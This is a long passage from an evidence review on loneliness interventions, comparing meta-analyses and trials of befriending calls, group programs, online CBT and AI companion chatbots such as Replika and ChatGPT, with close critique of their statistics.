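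Danvers concludes that lonely people need a group that is committed to doing the psychological work together. This may be right, but separate averages for content and format can't show that the combination works best. If many of the psychological programs met in groups, part of their success may have come from the company, which would weaken the evidence for the cognitive theory. A woman who attends eight weekly sessions with the same six people, all of whom admit that they are lonely, gets to know them while she learns to question her thoughts.

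### When only controlled comparisons count

*What works to reduce loneliness* (Blodgett, Tiley and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 programs published since 2008, mostly in Europe and North America. About half of the studies had no control group, so the main analysis compares people's loneliness before and after a program. Loneliness fell most after psychological interventions (−0.79), followed by social interaction (−0.50), which is roughly what other reviews call social network interventions, and social support (−0.34).

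Blodgett and colleagues also compared the change in each group for the studies that had control groups, and the order at the top reversed. Social interaction averaged −0.69 (interval −1.24 to −0.13), psychological interventions −0.64 (−1.37 to 0.09) and social support −0.30 (−0.48 to −0.11). *Appendix 5 Meta-analyses and Forest plots*, which accompanies a version of the review that the British government published, describes these controlled comparisons as generally the most robust estimates.

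The confidence intervals are too wide for the difference between −0.69 and −0.64 to mean anything, and only six studies of social interaction had usable control groups. The average effect of psychological interventions is not statistically significant because the trials' results varied so much, which is not evidence that therapy fails. The more reliable finding is that social support again had the smallest effect, about −0.3, which is very close to the figure from Lasgaard's much larger set of studies.

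The kind of activity also mattered. In the before-and-after data, programs built around art, music or culture averaged −0.87, though the interval ran from −1.64 to −0.09. A mixed group of other single activities, including exercise, food delivery, online groups, and visits from animals or robots, averaged −0.01. Bringing people together or delivering something to their homes is evidently not enough. A choir gives its members a shared task and a reason to return, and it lets them become friends gradually without having to admit to being lonely. This could plausibly explain the difference, but Blodgett and colleagues could not test it because too few studies described their programs in enough detail.

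Whether contact helps also depends on whether the goal is to reduce isolation or loneliness. Masi and colleagues suggest that support and chances to meet people may do more for isolation, because the quality of people's relationships predicts loneliness better than the number of friends they have. For example, an isolated man who joins a walking group sees people every week, but he may still believe that they only tolerate him. Masi and colleagues argue that work on social skills and social cognition addresses loneliness more directly because it aims to improve the quality of relationships.

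### Whether the effects last

Reviewers appear to disagree about what happens after a program ends. Lasgaard and colleagues found that effects one to six months later were comparable to the immediate ones, based on 72 studies, not all of them randomized. Masi and colleagues also got much the same results when they used later measurements from the 13 studies that had them.

*Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, a meta-analysis of 16 randomized trials, found no significant effect at follow-up. The average effect was 0.65 just after the programs and 1.91 at follow-up, with positive values meaning less loneliness. But only six trials had follow-up data, their results varied enormously, and the interval for the later average ran from −1.87 to 5.69. That range includes great benefit, great harm and no effect. The follow-up result is therefore too imprecise to give much reason to think that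 the benefits fade.

The benefits probably last for a few months, but studies with follow-ups may not be typical. Researchers are more likely to follow up after a program that seemed to work, and participants who feel better may be more willing to respond. Six months is also a short time for a condition that can last years.

### Small studies, waitlists and people who were not lonely

All of these averages could be too optimistic because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes. If this happens, published small studies will show bigger effects than large ones, since a small study needs a big effect to look impressive. Blodgett and colleagues found clear signs of this in their controlled comparisons but not in their before-and-after data, which are otherwise less trustworthy. Masi and colleagues calculated that it would take 374 unpublished studies with no effect to reduce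 their average to almost zero. This suggests that loneliness programs do have some effect, but including a much smaller number of missing studies could still halve the average.

Some published results are hard to believe. One trial in *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* had an effect size of 8.81 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 8.05 points, this would be a drop of 71 points on the UCLA scale, where the highest and lowest possible scores are only 60 points apart.

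*Systematic review and meta-analysis of mechanistic loneliness interventions for older adults* (Coppola et al., 2025) sorted programs by the process they were meant to change, such as tolerance of distress or acceptance of aging, instead of using the older categories. The average effect was −1.11, about twice what other reviews found, but the trials differed so much that this average gives almost no idea of what a new program would do. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* calculates a prediction interval, the range in which a new program's effect would probably fall, of about −6.89 to 4.67. The same article concludes that "no review identifies a universally superior intervention" and that a program is more likely to help people who have the problem it addresses.

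The averages also mix trials that used waitlists, which tend to make a program look better, with trials that used active controls. When a trial had several control groups, Masi and colleagues used the one they expected to differ most from the program. For example, one trial compared breast cancer patients who had group meetings and telephone support with patients who had only telephone support, and with patients who were only mailed educational materials. The published effect of −0.51 comes from the comparison with the mailed materials, so it doesn't measure how much the meetings added to the calls.

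Many participants were also not especially lonely at the start. *Interventions Associated With Reduced Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults* pooled 44 studies of loneliness, and only seven required people to be lonely to enroll. Someone who isn't very lonely has little room to improve, however good the program is. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* found larger effects in trials whose participants were lonelier at the start.

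Strategies are hard to compare when their trials recruit different kinds of people. In the 2011 data, both trials with students accepted only people who scored well above average on loneliness. Most of the support trials recruited people because they were frail or had cancer, HIV, arthritis or some other illness. Therapy may look stronger than support partly because researchers tend to offer therapy to people who are lonely and support to people who are ill. Only a trial that randomly assigns equally lonely people to therapy or support can settle this.

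### Where companion AI fits

A typical companion app resembles a social support intervention, offering regular company to one user at a time through a screen. The reviews found modest effects for interventions with each of these features. In the newer meta-analysis by Lasgaard and colleagues, social support averaged −0.32 and individual programs −0.31. Their earlier version found −0.38 for digital programs and −0.49 for non-digital ones. Befriending, mentoring and peer support averaged −0.28 in Blodgett's before-and-after data.

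These figures describe overlapping sets of programs, so they shouldn't be added together, and one penalty shouldn't be applied after another. As a first guess, they suggest an effect of about −0.3, or two to three UCLA points. This may be optimistic for a chatbot, because most befriending calls come from a person who has chosen to spend time with the lonely person and might notice if he stopped answering. It could also be too pessimistic, because a volunteer calls once a week and a chatbot is there every night. Evidence from earlier internet programs doesn't narrow the guess much. SBU's *Interventions to reduce involuntary loneliness* cites an average of −0.85 for computer and internet programs, but from only four studies, with an interval from −1.8 to 0.1.

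Reviewers have categorized machines differently. Masi and colleagues classed visits from a robot dog as social support, along with visits from live dogs. Blodgett and colleagues put robots under social interaction but the Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, under social support. In the robot dog trial, nursing home residents received weekly visits from either a live dog or the robot. The trial might have provided early evidence about artificial company, but Masi and colleagues included only the live dog result, −0.88, in their 2011 averages. They reasoned that more research supported real pets.

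The categories also describe what a program does, and one chatbot can fit several of them in an evening. If Martin complains that Ruth hasn't answered and the chatbot keeps him company, it is providing support. If it asks what else her silence might mean, it is doing something closer to CBT, and if it tells him about a choir that meets on Tuesdays, it is at least pointing toward a social network intervention. The reviews give a developer some reason to prefer the last two. But they can't show that a chatbot would get the same results as a therapist or a choir, and if Martin only talks to it alone, he misses any benefit that people in these trials got from being in a group.

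## Trials that compare friendly contact, therapy and group membership

The largest trial to compare company with other help for lonely people, HEAL-HOA (Helping Alleviate Loneliness in Hong Kong Older Adults), tested friendly phone calls against calls that taught people to plan activities or practice mindfulness. The friendly calls resemble a chatbot that keeps its user company, and the other calls resemble one that gives its user something to work on. The calls that taught these skills reduced loneliness slightly more than the friendly calls, and other trials have found that friendly company helps too.

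### Eight phone calls in Hong Kong

*Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,151 lonely, poor people aged 65 or older for a year. All of them lived alone and had no internet at home. Volunteers aged 50 to 70, who felt lonely themselves, phoned them after 12 hours of training in one kind of call. Every participant was to receive eight half-hour calls over four weeks, so any difference between the groups should come from what happened during the calls.

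In the befriending calls, volunteers chatted about whatever the participant liked, such as the weather or television, and taught no skills. In behavioral activation, volunteers explained how activity affects mood, then helped the participant choose a part of life to improve and plan how to do it. For example, a widow who missed playing mahjong might decide to go to the community center on Thursday and work out who could walk there with her. In the mindfulness calls, volunteers taught people to notice bodily sensations and to meet stress with acceptance.

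Kwok, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported the early results in *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation*. After a month, all three groups were less lonely and did not differ significantly on the UCLA scale. At three months, two months after the calls ended, the befriending group had become slightly lonelier again, while the other two had kept improving. Loneliness scores were 1.96 points lower with behavioral activation than with befriending (SMD −0.45), and 1.49 points lower with mindfulness (SMD −0.34).

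The published differences match the gaps between the groups' average scores at three months, but the behavioral activation group was already 1.1 points less lonely than the befriending group before the first call. Compared with befriending, average loneliness fell only about 0.85 points more with behavioral activation and about 1.6 points more with mindfulness.

The same problem probably explains an odd result on a second questionnaire, the De Jong Gierveld scale, which runs from 0 to 6. Kwok and colleagues report that befriending did better than mindfulness on this scale, but the mindfulness group's average fell further, from 4.8 to 4.3, while the befriending group's fell from 4.3 to 4.1. The befriending group ended up less lonely because it started with a lower average.

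At 12 months, after adjusting for starting scores, people who had received behavioral activation scored 0.73 points lower on the UCLA scale than those who had received befriending (interval 0.16 to 1.29), and people who had learned mindfulness scored 0.72 points lower (0.20 to 1.24). Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they are very small (SMD −0.11). Tang and colleagues had decided in advance that a person would need to improve by at least 2.86 points for the change to matter. They found larger differences between the groups among participants who had improved that much, but looking only at people who improved can't show that the calls were the reason.

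Most of the improvement was common to all three groups. The befriending group's average loneliness score fell from 51.5 to 48.8 over the year, and the other two groups ended at 48.0. Because everyone received calls, it is unclear how much of the improvement the calls caused. Hong Kong also relaxed its strictest pandemic rules during the trial, and some people may have become less lonely because they could go out again.

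By 12 months, 61% of participants had dropped out, so a difference of 0.7 points is hard to trust. When Tang and colleagues analyzed people who had followed their program properly, the advantage over befriending was no longer significant.

In the befriending group, 77% of participants completed at least six calls, compared with 63% for behavioral activation and 48% for mindfulness. The mindfulness figure was low partly because pandemic rules delayed the volunteers' training and many participants gave up waiting. Still, some people probably prefer a chat to homework. A developer who chose among the three programs by completion rate would have picked befriending, which reduced loneliness the least.

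### Did the calls work by bringing people together?

Tang and colleagues also examined whether the structured calls worked by giving people more of a social life. Six months after the trial began, participants answered questions about their contact with family and friends, scored from 0 to 30. The behavioral activation group scored 0.85 points higher than the befriending group, and each extra point went with a loneliness score 0.12 points lower at 12 months. The part of the effect that ran through contact was therefore:

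0.85 × (−0.12) ≈ −0.10 UCLA points

This is 13.5% of the total effect by Tang and colleagues' estimate. The figure for mindfulness is 18%.

The researchers conclude that the treatments worked mainly by reducing isolation, since the rest of the effect was not statistically significant. But for behavioral activation, the rest of the effect was −0.63 points, about six times as large as the part attributed to reduced isolation. That estimate was too imprecise to be significant. Even the 13.5% attributed to reduced isolation is uncertain, because the researchers assigned who received calls but not how isolated people were. Someone whose health improved, for instance, might both see more people and feel less lonely.

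The mindfulness result is more surprising, because those calls focused on the body and on stress, yet people who received them gained at least as much contact as those who planned activities. Tang and colleagues suggest that mindfulness makes people more aware of friendly signals and readier to seek support. If so, changing how people thought and felt led them to have more company.

HEAL-HOA doesn't directly test the theory that lonely people stay lonely because of negative beliefs about others, since neither treatment targets social cognition alone. Behavioral activation mostly targets what people do, although the volunteers also helped participants with negative thoughts that kept them inactive. Mindfulness teaches people to respond differently to an unpleasant thought, whereas CBT would have them check whether it is true. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of mechanistic loneliness interventions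 for older adults* puts social behavioral activation and work on thoughts in separate categories. The trial is better evidence that teaching lonely people something helps than that they need to change their view of others.

### Friendly calls compared with no calls

A trial in Texas shows more clearly what friendly calls can do, because half the participants received none. Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues report it in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness* (2021). In the summer of 2020, they recruited 240 clients of Meals on Wheels, a charity that delivers food to people at home. The clients were 69 on average, and more than half lived alone. The researchers randomly chose 120 of the 240 to receive calls for four weeks.

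The 16 callers were 17 to 23 years old and had about two hours of training, none of it in therapy. Their task was to listen and ask about whatever the other person brought up. They called participants on five days in the first week. Participants could then choose to have two to five calls a week, and most (58%) kept all five.

Average loneliness on the three-item UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9, fell from 6.5 to 5.2 in the group that received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 in the other group. The standardized mean difference was −0.48. Anxiety and depression also improved. The proportion of people with at least mild anxiety fell from 50% to 36% in the group that received calls and hardly changed in the other group.

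Participants did not report significantly more contact with family and friends, so the calls seem to have made people less lonely without otherwise improving their social lives. This is encouraging for companion AI, because a chatbot might also offer a patient listener every day. However, Kahlon and colleagues measured loneliness just as the calls ended. People who have spoken to a friendly student almost every day for a month will naturally say they lack company less often, but they may feel differently a month later.

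Scores on the De Jong Gierveld scale also did not differ significantly. Kahlon and colleagues suggest that the scale measures thoughts about relationships, while their calls changed feelings. But Kwok and colleagues describe the same scale as measuring behavior, such as relying on others, so this explanation is little more than a guess.

Company also helped in trials other than Kahlon's. *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* reports that calls from nursing students reduced loneliness among older people in Spain. Huang et al. (2025), in *The effectiveness of social support interventions on loneliness among older people*, found an average standardized mean difference of −0.60 across 19 trials, though the results varied widely.

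The Texas and Hong Kong results are compatible because the trials made different comparisons. Friendly calls can be much better than nothing and still slightly worse than calls that also teach a skill. Their benefit may also fade sooner. In Hong Kong, the befriending group was significantly less lonely when the calls ended than at the start, but two months later the difference from the start was no longer significant. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* concludes that services should specify what happens during a call instead of treating the number of calls as the treatment.

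A chatbot doesn't have to stop after four weeks, so a benefit that fades when the calls end might matter less. But neither trial shows whether friendly calls would still help if they continued for a year.

### Joining groups compared with therapy

Psychologists in Australia based their program, Groups 4 Health, on the idea that people are less lonely when they feel they belong to groups. Members first learn why groups matter for health. They draw a map of the groups in their lives, plan how to get more out of them, and then plan how to join new ones. A month later, they meet again to review how it went.

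Cruwys, Haslam and colleagues (2021), in *Groups 4 Health versus cognitive–behavioural therapy for depression and loneliness*, compared the Groups 4 Health program with group CBT. They recruited 174 people aged 15 to 25 in Queensland who felt lonely and low. Once at least five people had signed up for a group, the researchers randomly assigned the whole group to one program or the other. Both programs had five 75-minute meetings, so participants spent the same amount of time with other people.

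Loneliness fell by 1.07 standard deviations in Groups 4 Health and by 0.89 in CBT. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, and the trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may be natural recovery. After 12 months, the Groups 4 Health members scored 0.68 points lower than the CBT members on a four-item version of the UCLA scale, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.43 to 0.07, so chance could explain it. Three of the researchers had helped develop Groups 4 Health, although the analysis was blind to which program was which.

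The timing is more informative than the final scores. Loneliness dropped steeply in both programs by the end of the second meeting, before the Groups 4 Health members had made plans to join anything. They had only heard about the value of groups and drawn their maps. It may have been a relief to sit in a room with other lonely people, or participants may have signed up at a low point and started to recover. After the second meeting, loneliness leveled off in the CBT groups but kept falling in Groups 4 Health, as one would expect if plans to join groups take time to reduce loneliness.

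Cruwys and colleagues acknowledge that the CBT may have worked as much because people did it in a group as because of its content. The CBT was also a standard program for depression, so the trial can't show how well therapy aimed at expectations of rejection would have worked.

An earlier trial compared Groups 4 Health with usual treatment in 120 adults. *A randomised feasibility trial comparing group and individual format GROUPS FOR HEALTH* reports that loneliness fell by 1.04 standard deviations in the program and 0.33 with usual treatment. But *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* reports that 36% of those in the program dropped out, compared with 24% of those receiving usual treatment.

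A chatbot could help someone draw the map and make the plans, but it couldn't supply the room full of people.

### Therapy without a group

*Therapist-Guided Internet-Based Treatments for Loneliness* (Käll, Bäck and colleagues, 2021) tested two online therapies with 170 Swedish-speaking adults who were distressed by loneliness. Over nine weeks, 68 people received CBT, 68 received interpersonal therapy, and 34 were on a waiting list. In both programs, people worked through nine modules of reading and exercises on their own, and a therapist sent them written feedback every week.

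The CBT program dealt with habits of thought and behavior, such as avoiding people. Interpersonal therapy focuses on how mood depends on relationships, especially when someone has lost support. At the end, the CBT group scored 5.2 points lower on the full UCLA scale than the waitlist group (SMD −0.71) and 3.9 points lower than the interpersonal therapy group (SMD −0.53). The interpersonal therapy group scored 1.4 points lower than the waitlist group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

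Of the trials described here, this one best supports the view that loneliness lasts because of how people think and act. Apart from the therapist's weekly message, the CBT program did not provide company or introduce anyone to new friends, yet loneliness fell by more than in most trials. The result agrees with an earlier pilot trial, in which CBT reduced loneliness with an SMD of −0.77 against a waitlist. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention* reports that participants in the pilot were even less lonely two years later.

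CBT's lead over interpersonal therapy may not have lasted. In the four months after treatment, the CBT group's average loneliness score rose by 1.7 points and the interpersonal therapy group's fell by 1.25. Neither change was significant, but together they would remove about three-quarters of the gap. The interpersonal program was also new, so it may have failed because of its design. Käll and colleagues say they can't tell which parts of CBT helped, or whether attention from a therapist mattered as much as the exercises.

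*Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages* describes a later trial that looked more closely at the therapist's part. It assigned 243 lonely adults to a ten-week online CBT program with guidance from a person, the same program with automated messages, or a waitlist. The two treatment groups combined ended up less lonely than the waitlist group (SMD −0.57). They also avoided social situations less and became less sensitive to rejection, which suggests that the program changed some of the habits it targeted.

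People with human guidance ended up less lonely than those who received automated messages (SMD −0.42). A human guide can respond to what a person has written and may make them feel that someone cares whether they finish. A modern chatbot can respond far better than a standard automated message can, but it is less clear whether it can make people feel that someone cares.

### A week of talking to strangers

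Many people avoid talking to strangers because they expect rejection or fear running out of things to say. Earlier researchers had tried to convince people that these fears were exaggerated, but failed. In *Talking to strangers*, Sandstrom, Boothby and Cooney (2022) therefore tried to change people's expectations through contact alone, by having them talk to strangers.

In *Psychology researchers find that a simple “talking to strangers” intervention*, Manis (2022) describes a trial in which 286 students at a British and an American university did a five-day scavenger hunt on a phone app. The 29 tasks included finding someone with interesting shoes and finding someone drinking coffee. One group had to talk to the strangers they found, while the other only had to observe them.

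By the last day, students who had talked to strangers expected less rejection and felt more confident and less awkward. The change came gradually over the five days and was still there a week later. The observers also improved a little, so part of the effect may come from paying attention to strangers, or from answering the same questions every day. The students who had talked to strangers also reported more of these conversations the following week, but the instructions for counting them were unclear.

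These were ordinary students, and the result concerns what they expected from strangers, not how lonely they felt. Very lonely people might have a harder time, because if they approach strangers guardedly they may get cooler replies, and a bad first day could confirm their fears. Still, the students' beliefs changed without therapy or any training in questioning their thoughts, because they made predictions and then saw what happened.

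The scavenger hunt resembles the part of CBT in which people test a fear by doing what they are afraid of, but with a game in place of the therapist. If Martin expects a neighbor to snub him but says hello anyway and they chat, it is hard to say whether the chat counts as contact or as cognitive therapy.

### Why thinking and company are hard to separate

The trials suggest that contact can change how people think, and that a change in thinking can lead to more contact. Sandstrom's students had better expectations after contact, and the mindfulness group in Hong Kong had slightly more contact after a mental exercise. Group CBT provides company and works on thinking at the same time. A psychological intervention that does better than friendly visits may have worked partly by helping people find company or enjoy it more, so its better result isn't evidence that company doesn't matter.

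None of these trials randomly assigned lonely people to exercises in questioning their thoughts, chances to meet others, both, or neither, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Many practical programs combine them on purpose. *Nurse-led pathways* describes one, I-SOCIAL, that identified what was stopping each person from seeing others and then offered counseling, group activities and suggestions for things to do nearby. Loneliness fell compared with a control group and was still lower at three months, but nobody can say which part of the program was responsible.

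The distinction still matters for a chatbot because it can help with thoughts but can't be a human friend. A chatbot that teaches CBT may help a woman who can't leave her flat if changing her thoughts reduces loneliness directly, but it will do little for her if the change helps only when people go on to see others. The Hong Kong results give slight support to a direct effect, because more contact explained only a small part of the improvement. But the questionnaire measured contact by counting people, so it would have missed a change such as easier conversations with a daughter the participant already spoke to.

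Talking to strangers changed the students' expectations because a stranger could have rejected them, which a chatbot almost never does. The comfort the Texas callers gave might therefore carry over to a chatbot better than what the students learned.

But a chatbot could send people out to learn that lesson. The app in Sandstrom's trial only set tasks and awarded points, and participants learned by talking to strangers. A companion could suggest one small conversation a day, ask the user beforehand how they expect it to go, and compare the answer with what happened.

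## Experiments that give people an AI companion

People usually feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot, but trials of two to four weeks have mostly found no lasting benefit. In the one longer trial that also offered a human partner, only the human partner made people less lonely. The results differ mainly because some researchers ask how people feel right after a conversation and others ask how they feel in general.

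### A robot dog and a real one

In 2008 Banks and colleagues compared a living dog with AIBO, a robot dog, among 42 residents of a care home. The visits lasted half an hour and took place weekly for eight weeks, according to *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* reports that both dogs reduced loneliness by similar amounts compared with usual care.

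The trial was small, and *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing* classes it as non-randomized, so the groups may have differed from the start. Someone presumably also had to bring the robot to each resident, and those weekly visits could themselves have reduced loneliness. When *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* combined the AIBO result with a trial of Paro, a robot seal, the average SMD was −0.51, but the interval included zero (−1.24 to 0.22).

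### Relief after a conversation

Unlike the robot dog, a chatbot can hold a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an April 2023 experiment in which paid online workers spent 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-3 and instructed to be interesting and very talkative. Some chatted with another worker, and some with Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person. The rest watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after.

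| Activity | People analyzed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did and more than YouTube did. The drop in loneliness was statistically significant after the chatbot but not after YouTube, which doesn't establish that the chatbot's drop was larger. The published figures imply that loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the chatbot than with YouTube, with an interval from about −1 to 8. The drops after the chatbot and the stranger differed by less than half a point, but the interval extends more than six points in either direction. The experiment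 clearly shows that chatting with a chatbot is better than sitting alone doing nothing, but it doesn't settle how the chatbot compares with YouTube or a stranger.

Loneliness fell most among people who took the chatbot for a person. Their belief may not explain the larger drop, because only 37% of those told that Jessie was a person believed it, and the researchers analyzed only the believers. They may have been more trusting than the people in the other groups. They also started out the loneliest, so they had the most room to improve.

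The researchers also excluded about half of their 601 recruits because they failed a comprehension check. Most of these people got one confusing question wrong, and the results stayed significant when the researchers included them.

Participants felt less lonely after chatting with Jessie than they had expected. On a scale where higher numbers meant feeling lonelier and less connected, they predicted an average of 44 beforehand and later reported 34. The students in Sandstrom's scavenger hunt had been similarly pessimistic about talking to strangers. Some lonely people may therefore never try a chatbot that would make them feel better for an evening.

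De Freitas and colleagues ran a second experiment in April 2024 to find out whether the relief builds up. They used a version of Jessie that was based on the newer GPT-4 and kept a summary of what it had learned about each user, so it could refer back to earlier conversations. For a week, 314 people chatted with it for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after. Another 362 people rated their loneliness once a day without chatting.

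On average, loneliness was 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. The biggest drop came on the first day, and the drops on the other six days were about the same size. The relief doesn't seem to have built up from day to day, because chatbot users' loneliness declined over the week no faster than the control group's. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that loneliness may have declined even without the chatbot because people found it caring to be asked every day how they felt.

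People who had just used the chatbot were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. This comparison favors the chatbot because its users answered right after a friendly conversation, while the control group answered without having one. The later published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), accordingly describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

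### Feeling heard

One participant in the week-long experiment wrote that it felt amazing "to have someone (or something...I guess?) listen". De Freitas and colleagues tested whether feeling listened to explains the relief. In May 2024, they randomly assigned 1,381 people to talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4. The first was Jessie, the second was an assistant that would help with any topic but in formal, unemotional language, and the third would only do arithmetic, convert units and correct grammar.

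Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, and it hardly changed with the limited chatbot. Participants also rated how well the chatbot had performed, for example at keeping track of the conversation, and how far it had made them feel heard. On feeling heard, Jessie averaged 70.6 out of 100 and the assistant 24.9. The analysis implies that each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.13 points more relief, so the part of Jessie's advantage that ran through feeling heard was:

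(70.6 − 24.9) × 0.133 ≈ 6.1 points

This is most of the 6.6-point gap between Jessie and the assistant. Better performance seems to account for a further 1.2 points. (The working paper gives 2.7 for this figure and 1.2 for the comparison with the limited chatbot, but the two are probably swapped, since people rated the limited chatbot's performance much lower than the assistant's.)

The estimate depends on ratings that people gave while reporting their loneliness. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might answer every question favorably, and the estimated effect of feeling heard would then include relief that came from enjoyment. The difference between the chatbots is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. It shows that typing to a competent chatbot for 15 minutes is not enough to produce most of the relief, and that something in Jessie's friendlier manner matters.

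De Freitas and colleagues also worried that asking about loneliness before the chat had put the idea into people's heads, so they ran another experiment with 713 people and asked only afterward. Loneliness averaged 25.6 after talking to Jessie and 36.9 after talking to the limited chatbot, so the earlier questions had not created the effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* adds that neither distraction nor telling the chatbot about oneself is enough to explain it.

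If AI companions help mainly by making people feel heard, they provide much the same social support as the student callers in Texas. Nothing in these experiments suggests that companions change what people expect of others.

### A fellow student or a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether two weeks of this kind of support would reduce loneliness more generally. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have just left friends and family. They randomly assigned each student a daily task of texting an unfamiliar first-year student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before and after the two weeks.

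The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend. In Hepburn's *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li explains that Sam could remember a barbecue a student had mentioned days before, ask follow-up questions and respond warmly to good news. Li's team expected Sam to do about as well as a random student.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot or kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For a student who began with 45 points on the full UCLA loneliness scale, a 9% drop would be about four points and a 2% drop about one. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but only those who texted a peer felt less isolated and more positive overall.

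Li's team used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations. The model rated Sam's messages much more empathetic than the human partners', so Sam didn't fail for lack of kindness. A GPT model might rate another GPT model's style more highly, but the gap was large. The students showed less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot offers them no chance to give it.

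The Texas trial makes this explanation less convincing. Its callers were there to listen, and the older people became less lonely without having to look after anyone in return. Some may have enjoyed taking an interest in a young student's life, though.

A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs, 14% of the chatbot group and 3% of the journal group continued. Li told Hepburn that about a third also exchanged contact details. A new acquaintance can also introduce a student to other people. In the terms used for older programs, texting a peer was partly a social network intervention, while Sam offered only social support. The trial is therefore better evidence for introducing first-year students to each other than for a special effect of text messages from humans.

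### Three weeks of Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika, a commercial chatbot, whereas Li's team built their own. They randomly assigned 183 American adults, recruited online, to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the trial.

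Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, which the researchers measured four times with the full UCLA scale. It also had no significant effect on a broader questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the word game group, the standard error of an SMD is roughly:

√(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.16

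If Replika's true effect were −0.3, the size that trials of human support suggest, a trial like this would find no significant effect about half the time, because an effect must be about twice its standard error to count as significant. Li's trial was not much bigger, with about 100 students in each group.

One difference was that, after one and two weeks, people using Replika agreed more strongly that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to right then. They averaged about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for the word game group. By the last day, the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano describe the result as a greater desire to connect with other people. If they are right, the effect might be good, since wanting company could lead people to look for it. But the questions didn't specify human company, and people may also want company more because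 a conversation has reminded them of what they lack.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score higher on the questionnaire about their social lives. The questionnaire may have missed subtle improvements, or people who feel warmly toward a chatbot may give it credit for things it hasn't done. A developer who relied on users to say whether the companion helps their relationships could easily be misled.

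PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another study of Replika, in which two groups began with similar loneliness scores. After one, three and five months, the group that talked to Replika was less lonely than the comparison group, which had access to counseling and mental health events. This is hard to reconcile with Guingrich and Graziano's result, because the benefit was already present after one month, only slightly longer than their trial. Their trial could have missed a modest effect, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but the five-month benefit needs to be replicated before developers can rely on it.

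### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these chatbot experiments with detailed results on different designs. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study.

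The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. Combining every mode with every kind of conversation made nine groups.

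Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so differences between the groups can show the design's effects, but these differences were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text. People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who could choose their topics. The standard deviation of starting scores was 0.77, so these are standardized mean differences of about 0.05 or less, far below the usual threshold for a small effect.

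Even these comparisons have weaknesses. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people talked, but the voices led people to talk longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text), and adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort the result. More than half of those who enrolled also didn't finish or didn't meet the study's requirements, and the people who completed a month of voice chats may differ from those who completed a month of typing.

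The finding about personal topics is harder to dismiss because in the French trial that Osmonbekov describes, people who had personal conversations with chatbots also ended the month lonelier than the control group. Talking about one's life every day may draw attention to what is missing from it. This could also explain why Replika users wanted company more after a week or two, although nobody has tested this directly.

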